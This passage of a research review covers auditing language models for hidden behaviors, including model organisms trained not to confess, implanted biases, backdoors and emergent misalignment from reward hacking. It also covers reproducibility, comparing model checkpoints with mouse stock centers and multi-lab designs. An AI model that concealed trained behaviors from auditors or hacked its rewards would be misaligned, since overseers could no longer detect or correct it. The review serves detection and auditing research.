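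An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful addition, which raised success to 58 percent, was a tool in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examine internal activity helped less, and one that steered the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent.

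The results also depended heavily on how the target had learned its behavior. The plain-text tool raised the success rate above 80 percent on models trained on documents, but its benefit largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then trained not to confess with the stronger method. An overall success rate for auditing would therefore depend mostly on the mix of targets.

### How the training method affects detection

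AuditBench did not fully control for how strongly each model showed its behavior, and a more frequent behavior is easier to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this. They used seven training methods to install three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. With one exception, they kept the frequency of each quirk within 6 percentage points of a common target.

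Most of the methods fine-tuned a finished assistant, but one, which Szablewski and colleagues call integrated training, required an open pipeline. They altered part of OLMo 2's own preference data and repeated the original DPO stage, so the model learned the quirk while training on thousands of unrelated examples. The result approximates how the model would have turned out if its ordinary data had happened to favor the quirk.

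They then applied four tools that examine a model's internal activity, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. The tools' success at finding quirks varied greatly between training methods, even though the quirks were about equally frequent, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Quirks from integrated training were often among the hardest to find, and those learned by imitating another model's answers were usually harder still. A tool that works on ordinary fine-tuned model organisms may therefore fail on a habit acquired during normal training.

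Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that one cause of such differences is accidental damage. Training that aims only to install a behavior can harm the model in other ways. In one released collection, the organisms had learned to answer only yes or no, and one gave no explanation when asked for its reasons. If an auditor learns nothing from such a model, the reason may be this damage rather than a well-hidden behavior.

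They propose three objectives for an organism. It should show the behavior when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the base model's knowledge and conversational ability. Its reasoning and internal activity should look natural, without an obvious trace of the extra training.

To compare training methods, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian. For all three biases, the DPO models stayed closer to the base model than the SFT models did. The largest difference was in general medical accuracy, where the DPO models scored 0.10 to 0.17 higher, with the base model's score set to 1.

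Mixing in ordinary chat data is a common remedy for unnatural internal activity, but it made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the style of the added data, such as its bullet points. Averaging the trained weights with the base model's worked better:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W_trained

Here W₀ is the base model and q sets how much of the training to keep. In one example with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before while bringing the model closer to its original abilities. At 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak to meet the study's threshold.

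Healthier organisms are easier to audit in some cases and harder in others. A tool that reads internal activity as words detected more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better conversational ability (−0.40). When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the OLMo 2 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a similar tool read quirks more easily in those whose knowledge was closer to the base model's. That fits poorly with a simple rule that realistic organisms are harder to read. Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the yes-or-no organisms with DPO, which restored much of their lost ability. The tool's results improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. All these results are correlations, so they do not show that the recovery made the models more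 readable.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent-misalignment models, which are also widely shared, partly avoid the limits of engineered organisms because their makers choose the narrow harmful data but not the wider misbehavior that follows. These models can therefore help explain how training generalizes. According to Wang and colleagues, the main papers on them also report how coherent the models' answers are, which helps distinguish a misaligned model from a broken one.

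More recent work uses reward hacking as the narrow behavior because it can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a clear rise in misalignment only in models that learned to hack. Black and colleagues' results were much less consistent, so the effect seems to depend on details of the setup that neither study has fully identified.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tested two ways to prevent the spread. Training with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable in that setting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked. Training on synthetic documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being an aligned model did not prevent the spread, although the models came to express this belief, even under hostile questioning and in debate. Tice and colleagues likewise found that their positive documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. In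 both cases, models learned to give the desired answers about AI behavior but did not behave accordingly after further training.

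## Reproducibility: what stock centers secured in biology and what checkpoints secure

Anthropic's models misbehaved widely after learning to hack their rewards. Black and colleagues trained other models in a similar way and did not reliably see the same behavior. Anthropic's result may have been a fluke, or it may depend on something the other models lack. In either case, many researchers would say the result failed to reproduce, but "reproduce" can mean at least three things, and shared models help with each to a different degree.

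Exact repetition means rerunning a computation, or repeating an experiment on the same kind of animal, and getting the same result. Fresh repetition means repeating the experiment with new random variation, such as another seed or another litter from the same strain. Generalization means finding the effect in a different system, such as another model family or another species.

Olmo 3 7B became more sycophantic during DPO. Someone who reruns that stage from the released SFT checkpoint, with the same data order and settings, is attempting an exact repetition, which also repeats every bug in the code and every accident of the seed. Running it with a new seed makes it a fresh repetition. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3, a different system, slightly lowered the same kind of sycophancy, so the Olmo 3 result could recur in every rerun and still not generalize to other systems.

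*The MMRRC as translational infrastructure for biomedical research* (Magnuson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes reproducibility from "translatability", the extent to which results in animals carry over to people. Well-documented mice remove some avoidable causes of irreproducible results, such as an unnoticed difference in genetic background. But the paper says that better reproducibility "does not necessarily establish human relevance".

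Animal researchers cannot repeat an experiment exactly, because no mouse can go through it twice as if for the first time. A second laboratory can at best use mice with nearly the same genes, and much of a stock center's work goes into making sure such mice are available.

### What a stock center does

The Mutant Mouse Resource and Research Center (MMRRC) is a network of four US repositories that the National Institutes of Health set up in 1999. *The mutant mouse resource and research center (MMRRC) consortium* (Agca, Amos-Landgraf et al., 2024) describes how staff process a new line of mice. They test its DNA to confirm both the mutation and the background strain, and check for pathogens and stray pieces of engineered DNA. They also freeze sperm or embryos and confirm that they can recover live mice from the frozen stock. The line appears in the catalog only after these steps, which take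 several weeks. Each line has a unique identifier that researchers can cite in their papers.

Mouse repositories find many errors in the lines they receive. *Use mouse biobanks or lose them*, a comment in *Nature* by Lloyd, Franklin and colleagues (2015), reports that 32 of about 200 lines from individual laboratories did not match their depositors' descriptions. Of 416 lines tested, 15 percent carried unintended mutations or genetic markers. Some colonies mixed mice with and without the mutation, so a laboratory could run several rounds of experiments on animals that lacked it. Lloyd and colleagues direct the repositories and were arguing for wider use of them. Their figures, from 2013, cover only lines that someone chose to deposit, and the error rate among other lines could be higher or lower.

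Labs need to check mice for infections as well as check their genes. Lloyd and colleagues describe two institutions that made the same mutation in a gene active in immune cells. At one of them, the mice died two months after birth from a bacterial infection that had gone undetected.

Many researchers still prefer to get mice from a colleague. In *The Cold Futures of Mouse Genetics*, a researcher describes the risk of spending several years of funding on one male mouse from another laboratory, whose line perhaps twenty technicians have worked with: "that's your career on the line". Researchers often had no alternative. Lloyd and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which only 12 percent of 4,848 published lines were readily available from repositories. Scientists had remade 2,655 of the lines at least once. Engineering a mouse from scratch could cost more than $20,000, while a breeding pair from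 a repository cost $400 to $600.

### Research materials before and after a move

Deposited materials may lead to more research because stock centers make them easier to get and trust, or because the centers collect the most important materials. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, separated the two explanations. They studied the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a very large stock center for cells and microorganisms, and counted citations to the articles that first described its materials.

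An earlier version of the paper, Furman and Stern (2006), gives the fullest account of the design. Three collections of cells moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to demand. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering each gave one up in the early 1980s because of institution-wide money problems, and the third moved after the scientist who ran it changed jobs. Researchers had already been exchanging these cells, but the moves made them easier to obtain and verify.

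For each article, Furman and Stern chose control articles from the same journal and year. Their main model of the citations that article i receives in year t has roughly this form:

log E[citations] = γᵢ + βₜ + δ(age) + ψ · moved

Here γᵢ allows for the article's own popularity, βₜ for the calendar year and δ for the article's age. The variable "moved" is 1 once the cells are at ATCC and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for controls. The proportional boost from the move is e^ψ − 1. Suppose an article's citations fall from 10 a year to 8 after the move, while those of a similar control fall from 10 to 5. Without the move, the article's citations would probably have fallen to 5 as well, so the boost is 60 percent even though they went down.

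According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the published study compared 108 articles whose materials had moved to stock centers against 108 control articles. Citations rose by 57 to 135 percent, depending on the version of the statistical model. The gain was 70 percent for articles in leading journals and 116 percent for those in lesser-known ones.

In the earlier version, the articles had nearly twice as many citations as their controls even before the move, and in a simple comparison that whole difference would have looked like ATCC's effect. Citations did not rise significantly in the years just before the move, which supports the claim that growing interest in the cells did not cause the move. But 121 of the 127 articles in that version came from the two transfers of the early 1980s, so the evidence rests largely on two events.

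Citations also measure use rather than correctness. HeLa, a vigorous line of cervical cancer cells, contaminated dozens of other cell lines that researchers believed to be distinct. One was KB, supposedly a line of oral cancer cells. Furman and Stern note that more than 300 articles used KB between 1998 and 2000, when the contamination was already well documented, and that many of those articles were cited extensively.

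The moves improved access and quality checks at the same time, so the main result cannot show which mattered more. There is some evidence that both mattered. The boost was smaller for cells that ATCC sold at higher prices, as expected if access matters, and larger for articles in lesser-known journals, whose readers had more reason to want an independent check. Open checkpoints are already free to download, so if the pattern carries over, an archive of models would add more by checking its files than by making them easier to get.

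### How black 6 split

Even a correctly identified strain does not stay the same. A breeding pair has four copies of most genes. If a harmless mutation appears in one copy, there is a one-in-four chance that it will eventually replace the other three throughout the line. With a mutation rate of μ per copy, each generation produces an average of 4μ new mutations in a gene, so the line acquires permanent ones at the rate

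4μ · ¼ = μ per gene per generation

Two colonies that breed separately for t generations will therefore differ by about 2μt mutations per gene. Careful breeding doesn't prevent this, because the mutations arise by chance and accumulate over time. Geneticists call this genetic drift.

Genetic drift has split the black 6 mouse, C57BL/6, into more than 20 substrains. The two most common are C57BL/6J, from the Jackson Laboratory, and C57BL/6N. According to *Genetic quality*, a review of how genetics affects reproducibility, the two have been bred separately since 1951. *Rapid Knockout and Reporter Mouse Line Generation and Breeding Colony Establishment* puts the separation at 220 generations or more by 2013. The review cites a comparison that found 36 small differences in protein-coding sequences, one of which makes 6N mice go blind. A separate, larger deletion disables the *Nnt* gene in 6J mice,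 which affects their insulin secretion. Goldstein and Wagers (2018), in *What's in a (Sub)strain?*, discuss evidence that the same defect impairs the mice's blood-forming cells.

These differences can reverse a result. *Genetic quality* describes a study of 6N mice without the gene for JNK2, a signaling protein. These mice suffered more liver damage from certain chemicals than 6J mice did, so losing the gene appeared to be harmful. But 6J mice were the wrong control, because the 6N substrain is more vulnerable to those chemicals. The mice without the gene suffered less damage than ordinary 6N mice, so losing it was protective.

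Lloyd and colleagues say the most frequent mix-up in the lines they receive is between 6J and 6N. The animals look identical as pups, and the names differ by one letter. *Metabolic differences and differentially expressed genes between C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N mice substrains* reports that many publications do not specify the substrain used.

### Frozen embryos

A stock center can limit drift by breeding fewer generations. *The Genome of C57BL/6J "Eve"* (Sarsani, Raghupathy and colleagues, 2019) explains how the Jackson Laboratory does this. The laboratory chose one brother and sister from generation 223 of the 6J strain, named them Adam and Eve, and froze embryos from three generations later. It regularly thaws some of them to restart its breeding colonies. Sarsani and colleagues estimate that the mice on sale in 2019 were no more than eight generations from Eve.

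The mice's labels record this history. F226p230 means the embryos were frozen at generation 226 and the thawed line has bred for four more generations. Without the "p", a researcher might assume that a mouse with a higher number had accumulated more mutations.

The public reference genome for the strain had meanwhile fallen out of date. It came mainly from four mice of generations 204 to 207, so researchers who compared current mice with it found differences that came from the strain's history or from errors in the reference. Sarsani and colleagues sequenced Eve to produce a reference closer to the animals that laboratories buy.

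Freezing embryos limits genetic drift but does not stop it. *Spontaneous 8bp Deletion in Nbeal2 Recapitulates the Gray Platelet Syndrome in Mice* traces a mutation in another Jackson strain, 129S1/SvImJ, which the laboratory also restarts from frozen embryos. Neither founder carried the mutation, which appeared later in the colony, reached customers, and has since disappeared from the stock. Two laboratories that ordered the same strain in different years could therefore have received mice with different blood platelets.

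### The same functions for models

A model archive can perform all four functions of a stock center, mostly at much lower cost.

| Function | For mice | For models | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate | Test the DNA for the mutation and background strain | Publish a hash of every file | The file is intact but has the wrong label |
| Preserve | Freeze embryos or sperm and test recovery | Keep every released version, with the software to run it | The software no longer runs on current machines |
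| Record ancestry | Note the generation and any thawing | Note the parent model, stage, step, data version and seed | The record omits a merge or a rejected branch |
| Distribute | Supply everyone from one source | Keep one official copy of each version | People use altered copies from elsewhere |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the hash, so two researchers can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same model. This takes seconds or minutes, while a mouse repository needs weeks for the equivalent check. Comparing hashes would also have revealed the problem that Yahia and colleagues found in OLMo 2 13B, where one model appeared under three names. It could not have shown which name was right, because that requires checking the file against a record of the training run.

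A model's name is not enough to identify it, because developers sometimes replace the files behind a name to fix an error. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face give every revision its own identifier, and a paper that cites the identifier "pins" the version. The identifier serves the same purpose as the final J in C57BL/6J. Users also repost models in compressed or converted form. A compressed copy can behave differently from the original, so a study that used one should identify that copy too.

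Identifiers let Agca and colleagues search for papers that used MMRRC mice, and they found 3,122. If a checkpoint turned out to be corrupt, researchers could run the same kind of search to find out which findings to recheck.

Preservation is valuable partly because nobody can predict which specimens will matter. Furman and Stern give the example of *Thermus aquaticus*, a microbe from a Yellowstone hot spring that had no practical use when ATCC received it in the late 1960s. More than 15 years later, it made possible the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. An intermediate checkpoint may likewise become useful when someone invents a new test, if somebody has paid to store it.

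### When the weights stay the same and the results do not

Copied weights do not drift, but a behavioral result also depends on the software that runs the model, the prompt and the scoring method, all of which can change.

Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce some of Pythia's recorded recitations, possibly because of small numerical differences between machines. Such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the model then predicts every later token from a different text.

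Prompts change because software wraps the user's words in a chat template, which marks whose turn it is and may add default instructions. If an update changes those instructions, researchers who repeat a test on the same weights give the model different input. Some templates insert the current date, so the same question produces a different prompt each day.

The way a model is scored can affect its result more than any change to the model. Mao and colleagues more than tripled one Olmo 3 checkpoint's arithmetic score just by changing where they cut off its output. Many studies of sycophancy and deception use another language model as a judge, often one that a company runs on its own servers and can update or withdraw. A sycophancy score might then rise from one year to the next because the judge has become stricter.

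Pinning the version of the test software makes scores easier to reproduce. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) ran a pinned version of the testing program OLMES on a public checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B. Where their question formats matched Ai2's, they got the same scores, including 26.9 on MMLU. Judge models are harder to pin unless their weights are open. Researchers can at least publish the model's answers along with the scores, so that others can regrade the answers without the original judge.

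### Why one recipe produces different weights

Retraining a model is harder than copying it. Even with the same data, code and seed, a second run usually ends with somewhat different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding.

A common 16-bit format called bfloat16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. When a sum comes to exactly 257, the standard rule rounds it to 256. Writing ⊕ for addition followed by rounding,

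(256 ⊕ 1) ⊕ 1 = 256 ⊕ 1 = 256

256 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 1) = 256 ⊕ 2 = 258

In the first line, the computer rounds away each 1 as soon as it adds it. In the second, it adds the two 1s first, and the resulting 2 is large enough to change the total. The same rounding happens in the more precise 32-bit format, but only from 16,777,216 upwards, so the relative errors are far smaller.

Each training step adds up millions of such numbers. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines their partial results. Different chips split the sum differently, as do clusters with different numbers of GPUs. After the first step, the weights may therefore differ only in their last digits, but each later step starts from the previous step's weights, so the gap can grow over thousands of steps. This is one reason Banaei and colleagues' same-seed control was inexact.

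Training software often has a "deterministic mode", which makes a computation give the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the word "reproducible" for computations that give bit-for-bit identical results on different kinds of hardware. Only this stricter property lets an outsider with different equipment check the developer's work.

### Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B to have this stricter property. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and was released in September 2026 with its pretraining data, its training code and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer and compare the result with the published record.

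This required fixing every choice that hardware normally makes for itself:

- Sums always run in the same order, both within a chip and when machines combine their results.
- To calculate a × b + c, some hardware rounds once at the end and some also rounds after the multiplication. Open-1B's software always rounds twice.
- Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while other chips normally keep them. The software makes every chip discard them.
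- Random numbers depend only on the seed and their position in a list, so it doesn't matter which processor draws them.

Data order needed similar treatment, because ordinary software shuffles data differently when the number of GPUs changes. Open-1B instead defines a single sequence of text segments, W₀, W₁, W₂, …, before dividing the work. With R GPUs, segment m goes to GPU m mod R, so changing R changes which GPU processes a segment but not when the model trains on it. A single machine can therefore do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and arrive at the same weights.

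The team used this during training. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts, and after each restart the engineers confirmed that the repeated steps produced the same hashes as before.

#### What the audit can establish

A successful replay shows that the published data and code turn one published state into the next. This matters when the developer might have something to hide. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. An ordinary open release can't rule out undisclosed examples, because outsiders who repeat the training expect slightly different weights even when all the examples were disclosed.

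Full assurance requires checking every step. If a developer had tampered with one of the 80,957 steps, an auditor who replayed 1,000 at random would have a 1.2 percent chance of finding it. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report for a machine with eight GPUs, a single GPU of the same kind would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. The volunteers would still depend on Gensyn's software library, which the paper describes as proprietary, so a replay with independently written software would be stronger evidence.

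Exact repetition is also useful for counterfactual runs, but it doesn't make a single pair of runs conclusive. If a researcher removes one document from Open-1B's data and trains again, hardware differences can't explain any difference between the two models. But removing the document changes the weights slightly, and that change can grow as a rounding error can, whatever the document said. Some of the final difference may therefore be unrelated to the document's content. To estimate how much, the researcher could replace an irrelevant document in another run, or repeat the comparison with several seeds.

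#### What it costs

On six machines with eight GPUs each, standard software processed 1.136 million tokens per second and Open-1B's processed 217,500, so reproducibility made training about five times slower even without hashing. Computing a hash at every step, as in the actual run, reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, about a seventh of the standard rate. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

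They had already recovered some speed by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, but this made the model's loss gradually drift about 0.2 nats from that of a standard 16-bit version trained on the same data. The slow training also limited Open-1B to 400 billion tokens, a tenth of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining data. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averages 31.9.

Bit-for-bit repetition is a poor use of computation for most of the questions about sycophancy, memorization and deception discussed so far. The same computation could cover five or more ordinary runs with different seeds, which would show whether a result depends on chance. Bit-for-bit repetition is worth the computation for checking whether a developer trained a model as it says it did. Open-1B allows this check only for pretraining, because the release has no post-trained version.

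### Fifty runs of Pythia

Fresh repetition needs several runs of the same recipe, which few developers provide. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, for a total of ten seeds per size and fifty runs including the originals. The seed sets both the initial weights and how the software shuffles and packs the text, so we cannot tell from these runs which of the two causes a difference.

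Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was mostly similar across seeds. The individual answers were much less so. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the same-sized model trained with seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. κ was about 0.5 by the end of training. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25 percent, the models gave the same answer to about 62 percent of them. Two models can therefore have the same score but get different questions right.

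A single training run is better evidence of how often a model fails than of which questions it fails on, because the overall rate is more likely to hold under a different seed. If sycophancy varies across seeds the way accuracy does, a model retrained with a second seed might give in to users about as often as the original, but on different questions. A study of why one model flattered a particular user would then explain behavior that might not appear in a rerun.

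Van der Wal and colleagues found that their measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds. They attribute this to unreliable tests, with too few or badly written questions, and doubt that the models really differed so much in bias, but they did not test this explanation. Whether or not they are right, a difference in measured bias between two single runs is weak evidence that the training recipes caused it.

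A simple calculation shows how much extra runs help. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and researchers train each of two recipes n times, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

σ · √(2/n)

If σ is 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is 2.8 points with one run of each and 1.3 points with five runs of each. A 3-point gap would be little evidence of a real difference with single runs, but it would be worth attention with five.

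#### The two runs that went wrong

Two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, both among the ten at 410 million parameters. Their loss jumped sharply during training, and their accuracy fell well below that of the other eight. A researcher who had trained only one run, and got one of these two, might have blamed the recipe. With two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate at that size could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

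Van der Wal and colleagues looked for warning signs in the weights. They described each checkpoint by statistics such as the size and spread of its weights, then used a hidden Markov model to assign it to one of five states. The eight normal runs passed through the states in order. The outliers skipped one state and later returned to an earlier one, and they departed from the normal order long before their accuracy fell. But the method could predict a run's final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computation.

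Seed studies are most needed, and hardest to afford, for larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one group that trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter design of Llama 2, each with a different seed and on 210 billion tokens of text. The group analyzed 21 checkpoints but had not released them when *PolyPythias* appeared.

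## Why uniform conditions can make results less general

The fifty PolyPythias runs show how much a result varies with the seed within one family of models, but not whether the result would hold in OLMo or Qwen. Researchers who work with mice have a similar problem, because a result from one laboratory may not hold in another. The usual remedy is to make conditions more uniform, but they disagree about whether this helps or makes the problem worse.

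### The standardization fallacy

Textbooks on laboratory animals advise researchers to use mice with the same genes, housing and care. This makes an experiment more sensitive, and many researchers have assumed that it also makes the result easier to reproduce elsewhere. In 2000 Hanno Würbel, who studies animal welfare, named that assumption the standardization fallacy. The argument against it has four steps:

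1. An animal's response to a treatment depends on its surroundings as well as its genes.
2. Uniform conditions make the animals in a study more alike, so the study measures the treatment's effect under those conditions very precisely.
3. Laboratories cannot match all their conditions. Noise, odors, gut microbes and staff differ from place to place.
4. A second laboratory therefore measures the effect just as precisely under other conditions and may get a different answer. Each result looks certain, and the two conflict.

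Suppose a drug lowers a mouse's activity by 10 units in a quiet building and by 2 in a noisy one. A laboratory in the quiet building reports a drop of 10 and a laboratory in the noisy one reports a drop of 2, each give or take 1. Each may suspect the other of a mistake, although both measured correctly. If each had kept half its mice in quiet rooms and half in noisy ones, both would have found an average drop of about 6 and seen that the effect depended on noise.

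If a difference between laboratories shifts treated and untreated animals equally, the measured effect of the treatment stays the same. But some conditions change the effect itself, which statisticians call an interaction, and better control does not remove this problem. Würbel told Katsnelson in *Are lab standards harmful?* that if standardization were perfect, "every experiment turns into a single case study".

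### The same mice in three laboratories

Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested six behaviors at the same time in laboratories in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. To keep conditions alike, all three laboratories used the same bedding, light schedule, apparatus and test protocols, and set up their matings on the same day (Crabbe, 2004, *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior*). They tested 379 mice of eight genetic types, some bred on site and some shipped from a supplier.

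Genetic type had the largest influence on almost every behavior, and the strains' alcohol preferences followed nearly the same pattern in every laboratory. But mice seemed less anxious in Edmonton, and some strains responded differently to cocaine there. In some tests, how much the strains differed depended on the laboratory.

Crabbe and colleagues never identified the cause, but a later study of pain suggests that differences between experimenters may have contributed. Laboratories in different cities usually have different experimenters, even when they share a protocol. In the pain study, twelve experimenters had, over several years, dipped the tails of 8,034 mice in hot water and timed how long each mouse took to pull its tail out. The experimenter's identity predicted the response better than the mouse's genetic type did, and a new experiment with 192 mice confirmed that the experimenter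 had an effect.

### Varying the conditions on purpose

Even if laboratories can't remove their hidden differences, they can vary some conditions within each experiment. Helene Richter, Joseph Garner and Würbel first tested this idea on existing data from 432 mice. Purdue University's *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009) describes 18 versions of one comparison between three strains, one for each combination of three laboratories, two cage types and three points in time. When the researchers analyzed each uniform version separately, they found nearly ten times as many false differences between strains as expected by chance. The excess disappeared when they regrouped the mice so that each comparison included mice from every environment.

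Skeptics objected that this only rearranged old data. The team then ran four new experiments and reported almost perfect reproducibility after varying just two conditions. Critics replied that the analysis treated 36 measures of behavior as independent when they were not, which made the result look far more certain than it was.

A larger test gave a weaker result. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, had six laboratories each order 64 female mice, half of them black 6 and half DBA. In the uniform design, the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material. In the varied design, they were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or a climbing structure. For each of 29 measures, the researchers compared how much the strain difference varied between laboratories with how much individual mice varied, using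 a ratio that would be 1 if the laboratories agreed.

The ratio was lower in the varied design (p = 0.049), but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.076) once the analysis accounted for where the cages stood in the rack. The earlier objection applies to these p-values too, because they treat the 29 measures as separate evidence. The ratio was well above 1 in both designs. Even in the varied design, DBA mice explored a new object for longer than black 6 mice did in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich.

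The likely reason is that these laboratories differed in things other than age and cage furniture. Each had its own experimenters, lighting and testing rooms, and several differed in food and handling. Varying a condition helps only if it makes the animals vary roughly as much as they do between laboratories.

### Sharing one study among laboratories

A more direct way to cover that range is to run a single study in several places. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) simulated this in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, using data from 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. In 50 of these studies, researchers had cooled rodents after a stroke, which reduced the damaged area of the brain by 47.8 percent on average. Voelkl and colleagues treated this average as the true effect, then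 simulated experiments with 24 animals each, drawn either from one study or in equal parts from two, three or four.

| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | 95% intervals that included the average effect | Experiments that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

Adding laboratories also improved the intervals for the 12 other treatments. Using more animals in a single laboratory made the intervals worse, because they narrowed without moving closer to the average.

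Some of the improvement comes from wider intervals, which Voelkl and colleagues defend as an accurate reflection of the uncertainty. The simulation probably overestimates how much two laboratories running the same protocol would disagree, because its "laboratories" were separate published studies that also differed in species, strain and procedure.

### The case for strict standardization

Researchers had good reasons to standardize. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, a review of mouse gut microbe research, lists fewer confounding factors, fewer animals and easier comparison between institutions as benefits. Standardization helps small studies most. When Voelkl and colleagues simulated experiments with only 12 animals, spreading the animals over three laboratories raised the share of missed effects from 30 to 36 percent. A researcher who first wants to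 know whether a treatment has any effect may reasonably start with uniform animals and test generality later.

Many genetic differences also persist across laboratories. Crabbe compared the activity of various strains in an open arena in Edmonton in 2002 with four other sets of results, the oldest from 1953. The squared correlation was 0.90 in each case. Anxiety on a raised maze was less stable, with a squared correlation of only 0.37 with a 1993 study, because three of the seven strains tested in both studies behaved very differently.

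Defenders of uniform conditions can also answer that laboratories should agree on more of those conditions. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a study of drug effects in mice in which a shared protocol substantially reduced the variation between laboratories. Its own experiments also followed shared protocols, but the effects of treatments on sawflies and flour beetles still depended on the laboratory. The mouse data behind the 2009 reanalysis suggest that stricter rules may have little variation left to remove. According to the 3R Research Foundation Switzerland, differences between laboratories accounted for 5.2 percent of the variance and differences between repeats within a laboratory for 3.1 percent, although the laboratories had matched only their cages, light phase and tests. The size of the strain differences varied between laboratories more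 than their direction did, so the disagreements were milder than the count of false positives implies.

Crabbe warns that if every laboratory adopts the same conditions, researchers may miss a genetic effect that does not appear under those conditions, or spend years studying one that appears only under them. Nobody would notice either mistake, because the laboratories would all confirm each other's results.

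"Blocking" removes most of the noise that varied conditions add, which is the strongest practical objection to varying them. Würbel gives the example of 16 treated and 16 untreated mice. The researcher uses two ages and two kinds of cage, which makes four combinations with four treated and four untreated mice in each. The researcher compares treated with untreated mice within each combination and then averages the four differences, so any effect of age or cage that is the same for treated and untreated mice cancels out. *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy* applies a similar idea to tumor research by splitting a study into batches. Blocking keeps conditions uniform within each comparison and varies them between comparisons, so supporters of uniform conditions and supporters of varied ones disagree less than they seem to.

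### The arithmetic for model families

For language models, the family takes the place of the laboratory. Suppose researchers want to know how much a change in training data raises sycophancy across model families in general. In each family they train a changed and an unchanged version from the same seed and take the difference in score. Each such pair counts as one run here. With F families and S seeds per family, the variance of the average difference is

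variance = τ²/F + σ²/(F · S)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between families, and σ is the standard deviation between seeds within a family. Baseline differences between families, such as one being more sycophantic than another, don't count towards τ because they cancel within each pair.

The table uses invented values of 6 points for τ and 2 points for σ. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

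| Design | Family part | Seed part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 family, 10 seeds | 36.0 | 0.40 | 6.0 points |
| 1 family, 100 seeds | 36.0 | 0.04 | 6.0 points |
| 2 families, 5 seeds each | 18.0 | 0.40 | 4.3 points |
| 5 families, 2 seeds each | 7.2 | 0.40 | 2.8 points |
| 10 families, 1 seed each | 3.6 | 0.40 | 2.0 points |

A team with ten runs in one family sees only the variation between seeds, so it would report a standard error of 2/√10, or about 0.6 points. Its result is almost ten times less precise than that as an estimate of the average effect across families. The team's 95 percent interval would include that average only about 16 percent of the time. With forty runs in the same family, the interval would be half as wide and would include the average about 8 percent of the time. Voelkl and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added animals to a single laboratory.

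A new family usually costs more than a new seed, because it needs its own code and settings. If setting up a family costs as much as c runs, the variance for a given budget is proportional to

(τ² + σ²/S) · (c + S)

With these values of τ and σ, a second seed in every family is a better use of the budget than more families only if c is above 18. Researchers still need repeat seeds in some families to distinguish variation between families from variation between seeds.

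If the effect hardly differs between families, one family is enough. With τ at 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.8 points for ten runs in one family and 0.7 points for two runs in each of five families. But researchers have to test more than one family to learn how large τ is.

The formula also assumes that the families are independent, but many share web text or teacher models. If this overlap gave their effects a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for two runs in each of five families would be 4.7 points instead of 2.8.

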